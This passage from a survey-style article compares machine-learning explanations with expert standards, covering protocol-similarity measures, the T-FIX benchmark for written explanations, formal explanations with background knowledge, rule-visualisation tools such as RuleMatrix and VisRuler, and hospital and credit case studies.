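The rows match in four of the seven columns, so the similarity is 4/7, or 0.57. If the model's rule also required a BMI of at least 30, the rows would match in six columns and the similarity would be 0.86. This measure is called XNOR similarity. Another measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of intervals that both rules allow by the number that at least one allows, which gives 2/5, or 0.40, for the rows in the table. The final score is an average over all the patients for whom every rule set gives a prediction.

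The score depends partly on cut-offs that appear in neither of the two rules. If the model had another rule that split BMI at 40, the table would gain a column in which both rows have a 1, and the similarity would rise from 0.57 to 0.63 even though neither explanation had changed. Sirocchi and colleagues plan to weight the intervals by their length or by the number of patients in them. Until then, the measure is better for ranking two models against one protocol than for judging a single model by its score.

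They used it for such a ranking. They trained one neural network on the data alone and another with a penalty that gave more weight to errors on patients whom the protocol classified correctly. In the version they examined most closely, these errors counted 2.5 times as much as others.

| | Data only | With protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.762 | 0.765 |
| Share of diabetes cases found | 0.599 | 0.689 |
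| Share of diabetes predictions that were correct | 0.684 | 0.657 |
| Relative accuracy | 0.903 | 0.965 |

The difference in accuracy is not statistically significant, but the other three differences are. All the improvement in relative accuracy came from patients who developed diabetes, because both networks were right about every healthy patient the protocol classified correctly.

The penalty was designed to improve relative accuracy. The result for explanations is more informative, because the penalty used only the protocol's predictions and not its conditions. Even so, the second network's explanations were closer to the protocol for every similarity measure and every number of extracted rules from 2 to 12. This remained true when Sirocchi and colleagues looked only at patients whom the protocol and both networks classified correctly. However, the comparison depends on how well the extracted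 rules imitate the networks. Their fidelity was above 85%, so a network and its supposed explanation could still disagree in some cases.

### Scoring written explanations against experts' criteria

Language models usually explain their answers in prose, which is harder to compare with a rule. *T-FIX* is a benchmark for such explanations. It builds on FIX, an earlier benchmark by Helen Jin and colleagues for explanations that consist of groups of inputs. FIX scores each group by how well it fits criteria set by experts. Each input's score is the average score of the groups that contain it, or zero if no group does, and the explanation's score is the average over all inputs.

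For example, suppose a patient record has four inputs: temperature, heart rate, age and bed number. An explanation groups temperature with heart rate, which scores 1, and heart rate with bed number, which scores 0.2. Temperature therefore gets 1, heart rate 0.6, bed number 0.2 and age 0, for an overall score of 0.45. The explanation loses marks for using the bed number and for leaving out age.

Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025), in *T-FIX*, extend the idea to free text. They cover seven tasks:

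- estimating properties of the universe from maps of matter
- classifying supernovae and other astronomical objects
- rating politeness
- naming the emotion in a comment
- identifying safe areas to cut during gallbladder surgery
- predicting cardiac arrest
- predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection

For each task, an AI research tool drafted criteria from the academic literature. Ten experts, including surgeons, astrophysicists and psychologists, then removed, added and reworded criteria for the tasks in their own fields. One criterion for sepsis is that patients over 65 are more susceptible to it. The experts left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged. They may have found the drafts good, but people editing a list also tend to accept items they wouldn't have written themselves.

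Another language model, GPT-5-mini, does the scoring in four steps:

1. It splits the explanation into separate claims and merges repetitions.
2. It gives zero to claims that have no support in the input or don't help to explain the answer.
3. It groups the remaining claims by the criterion they relate to, and rates each group as a complete match (1), a partial match (0.5) or no match (0).
4. It gives each claim the best score of any group it belongs to, and averages over all the claims.

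Suppose a model predicts sepsis for a 70-year-old and gives four reasons: a high temperature, a fast heartbeat, the greater risk for older people, and visible distress. The first two together satisfy a standard checklist that requires at least two signs of inflammation, so each scores 1. The claim about age scores 0.5 because it leaves out the threshold of 65. If distress doesn't appear in the record, that claim scores 0. The explanation's score is the average of the four, 0.625. The experts suggested grouping the signs because fever can satisfy the checklist only together with another sign.

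In January 2026 Havaldar and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.2-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. All three companies have since released newer models. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the six models on the four tasks that have a simple accuracy score. These results come from prompts that simply asked for an answer and an explanation.

| Task | Alignment with experts' criteria | Correct answers |
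|---|---|---|
| Supernovae and other objects | 0.63–0.89 | 4–24% |
| Emotion | 0.87–0.92 | 27–41% |
| Cardiac arrest | 0.32–0.68 | 39–68% |
| Sepsis | 0.36–0.56 | 59–65% |

On the astronomy task, the models mostly gave wrong answers and supported them with the kinds of reasons astronomers use. On the sepsis task, the model with the most correct answers (Claude Haiku 4.5) had the lowest alignment, and the one with the fewest (Gemini 2.5 Flash) had the highest. Across all seven tasks, Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent association between accuracy and alignment. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to question themselves first, didn't reliably improve alignment.

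Alignment is a form of conformity. It provides no evidence of faithfulness, because no step checks whether a claim influenced the model's answer. The second step checks only whether the claim is true of the patient. A model could reach its answer in some other way and then list the textbook signs of sepsis that are in the record.

The scoring is also uncertain. Annotators judged 92% of a sample of the alignment ratings accurate, but they were machine-learning researchers on the project and agreed with one another only moderately. The same figures appear in the 2025 version of the paper, whose scoring had no grouping step, so they may not describe the current method. Rankings can also depend on the scoring model. On the surgery task, GPT-5.2-Pro came last of the six when GPT-5-mini did the scoring, but first and second with two other scoring models.

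### Building domain knowledge into the explanation

A tool can use expert knowledge while it constructs an explanation, instead of comparing the finished explanation with that knowledge. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, do this for formal explanations, which come with a mathematical guarantee. A formal answer to "why this output?" is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other inputs take, and from which no input can be removed without losing that guarantee. For the invented loan applicant, this set is employment and instalments. A formal answer to "why not another output?" is a minimal set of inputs that could reverse the decision if they changed. Here employment and instalments each form such a set on their own.

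The guarantee covers every combination of inputs, including impossible ones such as an unmarried husband. Yu and colleagues therefore add background knowledge, written φ, about which combinations can occur. If *v* is the case, *c* the model's output for it and *X* the chosen set of inputs, the requirement becomes

for every *x* that satisfies φ and has the same values as *v* on *X*, the model's output is *c*.

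One example is a tiny model that predicts income. It predicts a high income for anyone who is married, a low income for any other man who is not listed as a husband, and a high income for everyone else. It predicts a low income for a separated man who lives outside a family, and the formal explanation is his marital status, his sex and his family relationship. Suppose φ contains the rule that every man living outside a family is separated. His sex and relationship now imply his marital status, so the explanation no longer needs to include it. But the answer to "why not a high income?" becomes longer. Without φ, changing his status to "married" would reverse the prediction, but φ rules out a married man living outside a family, so his relationship has to change as well.

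Yu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. Any "why" explanation contains one that is valid under the background knowledge and may be shorter, and any "why not" explanation that is valid under the background knowledge contains one that was valid without it. In tests on 24 public datasets, they extracted the background rules automatically from the training data. For neural networks trained on a lending dataset, the shortest "why" explanations fell from an average of 4.4 inputs to 2.5, while the shortest "why not" explanations grew from 1.4 to 1.9.

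The same knowledge changes how well common explanation tools perform. Yu and colleagues checked whether the inputs in each tool's explanations were enough to determine the output of boosted trees.

| Tool | Correct without background knowledge | Correct with background knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 38% | 61% |
| SHAP (computes Shapley values) | 73% | 94% |
| Anchors | 14% | 73% |

The models and the tools' explanations are the same in both columns. The scores rise because the check no longer counts failures on combinations that the background rules exclude. This test also favours long lists, since a tool that named every input would always pass. Most of the lists that passed contained unnecessary inputs.

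The benefit depends on the background rules being true. The rule in the income example comes from a table of six people and is false in general, because a man who has never married can also live outside a family. The mistake is harmless here because the model treats that man like a separated one, but another false rule could exclude a real case in which the output changes. The extracted rules averaged over 99% accuracy on held-out data. Yu and colleagues also list the rules behind each explanation, so that an expert can reject any that are wrong. These rules describe only which cases can exist, so an expert still has to compare the explanation with the policy or guideline to check whether the decision is right.

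Background knowledge can also improve explanations that have no formal guarantee. LORE, a method for explaining single decisions, creates artificial cases similar to the real one, runs the model on them and trains a small decision tree on the results. The tree provides a rule for the decision and other rules for changes that would reverse it. But random changes can produce impossible cases, and a rule based on them may describe behaviour that never matters. Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI*, add two kinds of constraint:

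- **Hard constraints** exclude impossible cases. In a model that classifies the movements of fishing vessels, for example, a vessel's minimum speed can't exceed its median speed.
- **Soft constraints** make some changes more likely than others. A model of COVID-19 in Spanish provinces uses weekly infection levels from one to four, and the artificial cases follow the transitions between levels that were common in the real data. They rarely jump from the lowest level to the highest.

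Experts may need a programmer to turn their knowledge into code. Cappuccio and colleagues tried ChatGPT and Google Gemini for this, and both wrote working generators from plain-language descriptions. The ChatGPT code still needed checking and debugging, which many domain experts can't do.

They report that the constraints improved the artificial cases, judged by realism, variety and closeness to the original case. An explanation based on more realistic cases should be more relevant to an expert. But soft constraints learned from past data also make unusual events rare in the artificial cases, and a health official may particularly want to know how the model reacts to a sudden outbreak.

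### When the guideline is incomplete or out of date

The main objection to these tests is that the standard may be wrong, in which case a good model should depart from it. How serious this is depends on whether the standard defines an outcome or predicts one. The welfare benefit rule defines who is eligible, so a model that finds a different pattern is mistaken. Even such a rule can go out of date. The UK has since given men and women the same pension age, so a network that had learned the old rule perfectly would now treat some of them wrongly. The diabetes protocol, by contrast, predicts an outcome that occurs independently of it, so patients' later diagnoses can prove it wrong.

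In the example with ten patients, Model 1 correctly classifies the one patient whom the protocol gets wrong, and Model 2 repeats the protocol's mistake. Model 2 still scores higher on relative accuracy, because the measure excludes that patient. Sirocchi and colleagues acknowledge that relative accuracy ignores patients for whom the protocol is wrong or gives no prediction, and say that it needs to be used with other measures. The obvious addition is the share of the protocol's mistakes that the model corrects, which is 1/1 for Model 1 and 0/1 for Model 2.

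Sirocchi and colleagues have reason to give special weight to new mistakes, since a hospital could be liable for an error that its protocol would have prevented, and patients benefit from consistent care. But a missed case of diabetes is just as bad for the patient if the protocol would have missed it too. The choice should depend on how doctors will use the model. If it replaces the protocol, they need to know about both new mistakes and corrected ones. If they consult it only when the protocol gives no prediction, they should look at its accuracy on those patients, which is 3/4 for both models. Pushing a model towards the protocol can also lower its overall accuracy. In the diabetes experiment, accuracy fell below that of the data-only network once errors on cases the protocol gets right counted more than three times as much as other errors.

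The problem is greater for *T-FIX*, because a claim that matches none of the criteria scores zero, just like an invented fact. If a model found a real sign of sepsis that the criteria omit, mentioning it would lower the explanation's score. The sepsis experts also said that diagnosis in practice is more flexible than rigid scoring systems. Havaldar and colleagues made the criteria easy to replace so that experts can correct them, but someone first has to notice that a low score is due to a gap in the criteria rather than a fault in the explanation.

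A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate. The first step is to check that the explanation is faithful. If it is, the next step is to look at what happened in the cases where the model and the standard disagree. For the invented lender, these are the 90 applicants whom the model rejects and the policy would approve. If similar people default unusually often, the lender has grounds for revising its policy, though the policy still applies until it is revised.

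The lender may not have the data to tell whether the model is right to reject the disputed group. The diabetes dataset records an outcome for every woman, whatever the protocol or a model would have predicted. A lender sees whether people repay only if it lends to them, and this model refuses everyone in the group. Unless the lender has records from before it used the model, it would have to approve some of these applicants to find out.

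## Visual and interactive tools for comparing one case with the whole model

The invented lender's model has three trees, so a loan officer can count the votes by hand and work out the general rule on paper. Real models often have thousands of decision paths, and an officer needs software to summarise them and display them legibly in order to compare one decision with all of them. Researchers in visual analytics, which combines computation with interactive graphics, have built many such tools. They differ mainly in what they show beside the single case: only its own paths, a table of rules, a map of similar paths, or other cases with the same explanation.

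### Summaries of one case's paths

An applicant follows one path in each tree, and a path summary merges these paths into one description. The refused applicant with one year in the job followed three:

- Tree A: no recent default, under two years in the job (reject)
- Tree B: under two years in the job, instalments above 20% (reject)
- Tree C: no recent default, instalments of 35% or less (approve)

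A simple summary keeps, for each input, only the range that all three paths allow. Here, the ranges are no recent default, under two years in the job, and instalments above 20% but no higher than 35%. Anyone who fits this description follows the same three paths and gets the same refusal. In the lender's records, these are the 90 rejected applicants whom the policy would approve.

In a forest of 500 trees, though, the description covers only the overlap of 500 ranges, which may be so narrow that it fits only this applicant. The description would still be faithful, but the officer would learn nothing from it about how the model treats other applicants.

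*iForest* (2018) presents a tool that summarises the paths of a random forest so that users can see how the forest reached a prediction. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues note that the tool's flow diagram, made of nodes and links, gets harder to read as the model grows, and that it handles only models with two possible outputs.

Mazumdar, Popolin Neto and Paulovich (2021) make a more basic criticism in *Random Forest Similarity Maps*. They argue that when a tool shows only the paths used for one case, the user can't tell how certain those paths are, or how much data supports them, compared with the forest's other paths. iForest was designed to let users compare paths in the context of all the trees, but Mazumdar and colleagues say it loses this context when it explains a single prediction. They say the same of ExMatrix, which two of them had built.

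In the invented refusal, an officer who sees only the applicant's own paths knows that Tree B applied a limit of 20%. The officer can't see from those paths that applicants with longer employment face a limit of 35%, so the 20% limit doesn't look unusual.

### Matrices with rules as rows

A matrix adds the missing context by showing rules from the whole model together. Each row is a rule, each column is an input, and each cell shows the range that the rule requires. Four rules reproduce all of the invented lender's decisions if the officer reads from the top and stops at the first rule that fits. The counts assume 100 of the 1,000 applicants have a recent default.

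| Rule | Recent default | Years in job | Instalments (% of income) | Output | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | | | reject | 100 |
| 2 | | | over 35 | reject | 120 |
| 3 | | under 2 | over 20 | reject | 90 |
| 4 (everyone else) | | | | approve | 690 |

The refused applicant matches rule 3. The instalments column shows that rule 3 has a lower limit than rule 2, and the column beside it shows that the lower limit applies only to people in new jobs. The counts are easier to misread, because they depend on the order of the rules. On its own, "under two years in the job, instalments over 20%" describes 140 applicants, but 50 of them already match rule 1 or rule 2.

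*RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) uses ordered lists of this kind. It needs no access to the model's internals, so it works for neural networks as well as forests. The tool estimates how the inputs are distributed in the training data and generates artificial cases with a similar distribution. It then records the model's output for each case and learns a rule list from the results.

The list of rules is therefore an imitation of the model. RuleMatrix shows each rule's fidelity, meaning how often it agrees with the model on the cases it covers, in green above 80%, yellow from 50% to 80% and red below 50%. Striped boxes show how many of those cases the model got wrong. An officer can then tell whether a rule misdescribes the model or accurately describes a mistake the model makes. The officer can also enter a new case, and the tool highlights the matching rule and shows the model's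 prediction. If the rule and the model give different predictions, the rule can't be the reason for the model's decision.

Ming and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a neural network trained on the Pima diabetes records, the dataset Sirocchi and colleagues also used. In the matrix of 22 rules, the network appeared reliable for younger patients and for people with very low or very high glucose. Ming and colleagues filtered out these patients and others with clear signs for or against diabetes. The network was right for only 56% of the 62 who remained, compared with 79% of the whole training set. A doctor checking an explanation for one of these 62 patients may find the 56% figure more useful than the explanation.

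ExMatrix takes its rows directly from the forest's decision paths instead of learning new rules, which removes the risk that a row misdescribes the model. However, each row is a path through one tree and represents only one vote in the forest's decision. In RuleMatrix, a single row decides the outcome, but only for a model that imitates the original. Users of either tool need to know what a row stands for before they treat it as the reason for a decision.

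A forest's own paths can also number tens of thousands, too many for one screen. RuleMatrix can hide rules with little data behind them, but these are often the anomalous rules that a reviewer most needs to see. In *RuleExplorer*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) designed a matrix that gives users access to all the rules. It opens with up to 80 rows, a limit they chose to suit the screen and the experts they consulted. An algorithm picks rules that together imitate the full model and deliberately includes some anomalous ones. The rules that cover the most cases come first. Other columns show each rule's confidence, coverage and anomaly score, which measures how far the rule departs from the majority of rules. Users can sort by any of these columns.

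To look beyond these 80 rules, the user zooms in:

1. The user selects one or more rows. A bar beside each row shows how many hidden rules lie close to it.
2. The tool collects the hidden rules that resemble the selected rows more than any other row on the screen. Inputs that many rules use count for more in this comparison.
3. It chooses representatives from this neighbourhood and displays them, indented, beneath the rows they resemble.
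4. The user can zoom in again from any of the new rows, or go back and try another part of the model.

Suppose a larger version of the lender's forest had hundreds of rules with a 35% limit and a handful with a 20% limit. An officer could select a common rule that approves people with instalments below 35% and look for exceptions among its neighbours. The tool compares rules only by their conditions, so a neighbour may well give the opposite decision. The officer could also sort the rules by anomaly score and start from the exceptions.

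Li and colleagues designed RuleExplorer with eight experts from banks and trading companies, some of whom later used it to find faults in real models. One expert asked for a way to see how changing a rule's conditions would affect the output. Without this function, a bank officer can find an odd rule but has to go back to the model to learn whether the rule affected the decision on a particular applicant.

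A matrix would also be a natural place to show the external standard. Sirocchi and colleagues' table already sets a protocol beside a model's rule, and the lender could similarly add its policy as an extra row. RuleMatrix and RuleExplorer have no such row, so experts who use them have to remember the policy or guideline and compare it with the rules themselves.

### How VisRuler divides the work

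VisRuler replaces the matrix with a map in which every point is a decision path. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues assume that two people use it at the same screen, and they divide the work between a machine-learning expert who may know little about lending and a domain expert who may know little about models.

| Step | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine-learning expert | Choose models that perform well and differ from one another |
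| 2 | Machine-learning expert | Choose which inputs to keep |
| 3 | Domain expert | Study the inputs that matter most |
| 4 | Both | Explore the decision paths |
| 5 | Domain expert | Interpret the selected paths |
| 6 | Domain expert | Decide which paths to save as evidence or for later use |
| 7 | Machine-learning expert | Train new models if the results are unsatisfactory |

The tool starts with ten random forests and ten AdaBoost models trained on the same data. Charts show the machine-learning expert how accurate each model is, which kinds of mistakes it makes and how many paths it has. By the time the domain expert begins to explore paths, the machine-learning expert has discarded most of the models and perhaps some of the inputs. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues describe the domain expert's role as often passive until step 6. With this division of work, the domain expert doesn't have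 to understand the charts, but a colleague who may not know the field strongly influences which rules the domain expert sees.

The tool records the lowest and highest value that each path allows for each input, which gives 18 numbers per path for nine inputs. A method called UMAP then places paths with similar numbers close together on a two-dimensional map. Each point's outline shows the path's output, and its size shows how many training cases the path covers. Points are fainter when the outcomes of those cases are more mixed.

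Two filters thin out the map. One removes paths that cover too few or too many training cases. A path that covers only two or three people may reflect a quirk of the data, and a very general one may say little about a difficult case. The other filter fades paths whose impurity is too high, meaning that their training cases had mixed outcomes. VisRuler's trees measure this by Gini impurity. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of a path's training cases with each outcome, then

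Gini impurity = *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) + …

A path with 18 accepted and two rejected applicants has an impurity of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The impurity would be 0 if all 20 had the same outcome and 0.5, the maximum for two outcomes, if they split evenly.

The filter for small paths is a weakness when experts check a model against general rules, because it makes the map easier to read by removing the paths most likely to be anomalous. RuleExplorer instead gives such rules priority. A small path may be noise, but it still determines its tree's vote for any applicant who falls into it.

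The domain expert looks at the map of all the paths, then ticks a box to show only those relevant to one case. A second display shows the selected paths in detail, with a row for each input and a bar for the range each path allows. A thick black line marks the case's values, and thinner coloured lines mark similar training cases. The expert can also select two groups of paths and highlight where their ranges overlap or differ.

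### A hypothetical loan decision

Chatzimparmpas and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical scenario involving Amy, a model developer, and Joe, a bank manager. The scenario uses a public German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, of whom the bank accepted 700 and rejected 300.

Amy keeps two forests and two AdaBoost models. When choosing between two similarly accurate forests, she takes the one with fewer paths because Joe will find it easier to explore. She keeps all nine inputs. The forests rely mainly on the applicant's account balance, while the AdaBoost models rely mainly on the length of the loan.

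Joe begins with the paths that describe the models in general. Amy notices that some paths classify fewer than 20 customers, so they raise the minimum number of customers per path, which hides 1,928 paths. Joe then selects a few groups of points on the map. He concludes that small, short loans and longer employment favour acceptance. High values for the status of previous credit payments and for the instalment percentage go with rejection, but this last pattern rests on only two paths.

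These patterns are the closest thing in the scenario to the "global standards" in VisRuler's workflow diagram. They all come from the models, and Joe never consults a lending policy. One is that applicants with no account were all accepted. A policy might well contradict this, but Joe treats it as something he has learned.

Joe then limits the map to a new applicant, number 90 in the test data, and fades paths with an impurity of 0.3 or more. Two fairly pure paths, one from each forest, lead to opposite decisions. Among the similar customers they cover, the bank rejected 8 and accepted 12. The two paths overlap only slightly in loan amount, loan length and age, so the applicant seems to be near the boundary between them. A shorter loan would favour acceptance and a longer one rejection.

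The forests predict acceptance, but the AdaBoost models predict rejection. Joe rejects the application because of the AdaBoost predictions and because one forest also contains a path that leads to rejection. He asks Amy to train better models.

The display helps Joe recognise a borderline case. The 20 similar customers have a Gini impurity of 0.48 as a group, close to the maximum, and a single explanation such as "the loan is too long" would not have shown this. But his reason for the final decision is poor. He counts the rejecting path as extra support for rejection, even though the other trees in that forest outvoted it in favour of accepting. He could have found an accepting path in the other forest just as easily. If the applicant asked for the reason, Joe would also have to say which of the four models had decided.

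### What the user study tested

Chatzimparmpas and colleagues also tested VisRuler with 12 volunteers, using data on happiness in different countries instead of loans. All were researchers who often worked with machine learning, though four had never used a method that combines several models. They watched an 18-minute video, practised for five minutes and answered five multiple-choice questions, each with four options.

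| Question | Correct answers (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Which input would you remove? | 12 |
| Which models perform well and consistently? | 9 |
| How many test cases are in conflict and need a person's attention? | 9 |
| Which inputs matter most for the happiest group of countries? | 12 |
| Which low value counts against placing one particular country in that group? | 11 |

That makes 53 correct answers out of 60, compared with about 15 expected from guessing. The volunteers could clearly read the displays. But the answer key came from the designers' own analysis of the same data, so the score measured how often the volunteers agreed with the designers.

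The second and third questions show the difficulty with this. Three volunteers preferred a different AdaBoost model from the one in the answer key. Their model had five conflicting cases instead of three, so their next answer was also counted as wrong, even though it followed from their choice. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues take this as a sign that their approach is essential for such decisions. The result also shows that the number of cases flagged for human attention can depend on which of two similar models someone picks.

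The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have done worse with a simpler display. No volunteer was a domain expert like Joe, and the volunteers did not work in pairs, so the study did not test the division of labour. No question required them to judge whether a model's reason was acceptable by any outside standard. The volunteers rated the tool 6.24 out of 7 on average, with the lowest marks for confidence. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues say a further evaluation could include both kinds of expert.

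Studies of similar tools have the same limits. Ming and colleagues tested RuleMatrix with nine people, six of them graduate students in computer science. The participants answered almost every question correctly, and some of their few mistakes came from confusing "29 < x" with "x < 29" in the written answer options. One participant struggled to understand that all the conditions in a row must hold together, which would be a serious misreading in a loan office. Mazumdar and colleagues had 15 participants, mostly graduate students familiar with machine learning, and reported 86% to 100% correct answers on most tasks.

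### Putting one case back into context

VisRuler only partly addresses the criticism about lost context. Limiting its map to one case changes the layout, so the user has to remember what the full map looked like. Mazumdar and colleagues' tool, RFMap, keeps the whole forest on the screen and highlights in red the paths that the case followed. RFMap draws each path as a pie chart that shows how certain its prediction is, and larger charts mean greater coverage.

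RFMap places two paths close together if they apply to the same people, whereas VisRuler does so if their conditions are alike. Suppose one path tests whether an applicant is under 25 and another tests whether they have been in their job for under two years. VisRuler would place these paths far apart, but RFMap would place them close together if most of the young applicants also had new jobs. RFMap's arrangement would therefore be more useful to a reviewer who suspects that job tenure is a proxy for age.

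In another hypothetical scenario, a data scientist called Karen examines a forest of ten trees that classifies breast tumours. The forest has misclassified three malignant tumours as benign, and Karen looks closely at one. The map shows that eight of the ten paths for this patient come from a large cluster of well-supported benign rules. The other two paths correctly predict a malignant tumour, but they lie outside the main clusters and cover only 0.6% and 5% of the malignant training cases. Karen takes this as a sign that they have learned little, even though their prediction was right. She knows the true diagnosis and refers the case to an oncologist. A doctor with a new patient would have only the map, which makes the two correct paths look the least reliable.

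Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation*, group whole trees instead of paths, using a similarity measure based on both the trees' rules and their predictions. Users can then study a few groups of similar trees, which takes less work than reading every tree and shows more detail than a single summary of the forest. For a disputed decision, such a display could help an officer see whether the trees that voted against the applicant all use variations of one rule.

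Other cases can also provide context. Explanation Explorer, the tool Krause and colleagues built for their workflow, groups cases that have the same explanation. Users start with an overview of the model's right and wrong decisions, then see the inputs that explain them, and finally open the records of individual cases. *Interpreting black-box classifiers using instance-level visual explanations* describes a related tool, Rivelo, for analysts who use models but don't develop them.

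In the example of the invented lender, grouping the refusals by the rule that caused them would put the 90 disputed applicants together. An officer who opened a few of their files would notice that they all met the policy. But the officer can't tell whether a reason is representative by looking only at the refusals that share it. If the tool reports only "employment under two years", the officer also needs to see the 50 applicants with short employment whom the model approved.

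### Comparing explanation methods and asking questions

The tools described so far mostly display one kind of explanation in different ways. *Going Beyond Model-Centric XAI towards Human-Centric Explanations* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko, 2026) compares several kinds on one screen. Its example is a random forest that classifies the movements of fishing vessels. The forest has 100 trees and, after cleaning, 9,515 rules.

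The screen has a grid for each possible output. Every row is an input, such as speed, and the columns divide its values into ten ranges. A cell is red if values in its range favour the output according to a feature attribution method, and blue if they count against it. A square inside the cell grows with the number of rules that use this range to predict the output. If the attributions and the rules agree, large squares appear in red cells. Users can view three attribution methods side by side.

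High speeds indicated forward movement under all the methods, but the results differed for curvature, which measures how much a vessel turns. Low curvature was a sign of forward movement according to LIME, the extracted rules and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values without looking inside the model. TreeSHAP, which calculates the values from the model's trees, gave the opposite result. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues favour the majority result, because a vessel moving forward in a straight line should have low curvature.

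This shows that straight movement and low curvature go together in the real world, but the forest might have learned something else. TreeSHAP could be describing a real oddity in the model, and Kathirgamanathan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have picked up a complex interaction between inputs. They nevertheless suggest giving less weight to a method that keeps disagreeing with both domain knowledge and the other methods. That could remove evidence of a fault when the model departs from what experts expect. Changing the curvature in some cases and running the forest again would be a safer way to settle the disagreement. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues report no user study, so it is also unknown whether experts can read three such grids without help.

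Tools can also let experts ask for the comparison they want. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) stores explanations of single decisions in a database and uses a language model to translate plain-language questions into database queries. The decisions come from a model that recognises scenes in photographs, and each explanation lists the objects that mattered for one image. If a user asks which objects appear with sculptures in living rooms, the system replies that walls do in 80% of cases and sofas in 60%, and shows example images.

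A version for loans would suit the representativeness check very well. The officer could ask what share of applicants with short employment the model rejects, and what share of everyone else. For the invented lender, the answers would be 75% and 20%.

But the translation has to be right. The main version of GLARE returned the correct result for 95.2% of questions similar to those in its training data, but only 35% of unfamiliar ones. Among the unfamiliar questions, it got none of the ten comparative ones right and only 12% of those in informal language. These results are for a small model that Google released in 2024, so a current one might do much better.

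Almost all the wrong translations still ran without an error. If the system did not recognise a question, it tended to use the nearest kind of query it could produce. Vasu and Mangannavar call this graceful degradation, since the database never receives an invalid query. They tested the system without human participants. An error message might be better for a loan officer, because someone who can't read database queries may not notice that the figures answer a different question.

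## What experts found when they checked real models

Krause and colleagues called a domain expert's plausibility check "semantic validation". They wanted this check in addition to accuracy figures because a model can be accurate overall and still make some dramatically wrong recommendations. The expert seldom uses a written rule, and instead compares the model's decisions with a mental picture of the problem, such as what usually happens to emergency patients on a certain drug. This mental picture covers many more situations than a policy document does, but nobody else can inspect it, and it can be wrong.

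### Hospital admissions at NYU Langone

When the emergency department at NYU Langone Medical Center admits a patient to the hospital, preparing a bed takes about two hours. The patient occupies an emergency bed in the meantime, so the hospital wanted to predict admissions early. Krause and colleagues, who worked with the hospital for a year, trained models only on the list of drugs each patient received, because drug orders are the earliest useful record.

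Their first dataset had 5,980 patients, of whom the hospital admitted 28%. The best model, a neural network, had a test AUC of 0.80. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen admitted patient than to a randomly chosen patient who went home. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Each explanation was the set of drugs that the team's software had to remove from a patient's list to reverse the prediction. The team then looked at what happened to patients who shared an explanation.

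Many of the reasons made medical sense. The network linked vancomycin, an antibiotic, and furosemide, a heart failure drug, to admission, and ibuprofen to being sent home. Other reasons were weak. The most common explanation was sodium chloride, a drip that mostly supports other treatment, and the network made many mistakes about patients with this explanation. It also did badly on patients given diatrizoate meglumine before a scan. An order for this drug doesn't show what the scan will find, so the team concluded that they needed more information about the patients rather than a better model of the same data.

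They gathered a second dataset of 154,580 patients, which included the final diagnoses.

| Data | Best test AUC |
|---|---|
| First dataset, drugs only | 0.80 |
| Second dataset, drugs only | 0.68 |
| Second dataset, drugs only, leaving out patients with no recorded drug | 0.80 |
| Second dataset, drugs and diagnoses | 0.88 |

The AUC of 0.68 was low because a single explanation covered 62,776 patients with no recorded drug, about half of the test data. The hospital had admitted 11,394 of them, or 18%, close to the 20% for all patients. People who really needed no medication should have been admitted far less often, so the team suspected a recording error. The first dataset had contained no such patients. The rise from 0.68 to 0.88 therefore probably overstates how much the diagnoses helped, although Krause and colleagues don't give the AUC with diagnoses for the smaller group.

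The explanations revealed a more serious problem with the 0.88 model. Almost all of them now consisted of diagnoses, such as sepsis or a blocked small bowel. Doctors decide whether to admit a patient at the time of the final diagnosis, so the model was using information that arrived with the decision it was supposed to predict, a problem called label leakage. In effect, the model was looking up the admission rate for each diagnosis. The largest group, 2,619 patients, had the diagnosis "unspecified", and the hospital had admitted 2,105 of them. The team traced this to an old policy that let doctors leave out the diagnosis when they admitted someone.

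The team judged the weaker drugs-only model more useful. It could give a prediction early, and staff who knew which drugs were reliable signs could decide whether to trust it or wait for the doctor.

Sepsis is a good medical reason to admit someone, and the model did base its decision on it. A doctor who checked the reason only against medical knowledge would have approved it. Finding the fault also required knowing when the hospital records a diagnosis.

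The doctor and the machine-learning expert who made these judgements also co-wrote the paper presenting the tool. Before training the second model, they had noted that waiting for diagnoses would leave less time to prepare a bed. The explanations showed how completely diagnoses had displaced drugs, but someone familiar with the hospital's records could have predicted the basic problem without them. Krause and colleagues don't report whether either model shortened the wait for a bed. The doctors did find possible problems with care during the exercise, when they noticed patients who went home on drugs that suggested a serious condition.

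### Credit approval and share prices

The experts who used RuleExplorer, the rule matrix by Li and colleagues, did not write the paper, but they had helped set the tool's design goals. In the credit case, a bank account manager with two years' experience looked for faults, and a data scientist explained their causes and retrained the model. They used a public Australian dataset of 690 credit card applications. The model, a random forest with 200 trees and 7,085 rules, had an accuracy of 83.6%.

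The manager began with the common rules and saw that a previous default always led to rejection. He knew of real applicants who had received a card despite a default, so he searched the neighbouring rules for an exception and found none. The data scientist explained that banks' models usually reject all such applicants and leave disputed cases to staff. The manager accepted this and changed his expectation rather than the model.

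The manager then noticed a common rule with unusually low confidence. It covered some applicants whom the data listed as approved even though they had no job, no income, no credit score and a previous default. Most other applicants with these problems had been rejected. He changed the approved labels to "rejected", and accuracy after retraining rose to 86.2%.

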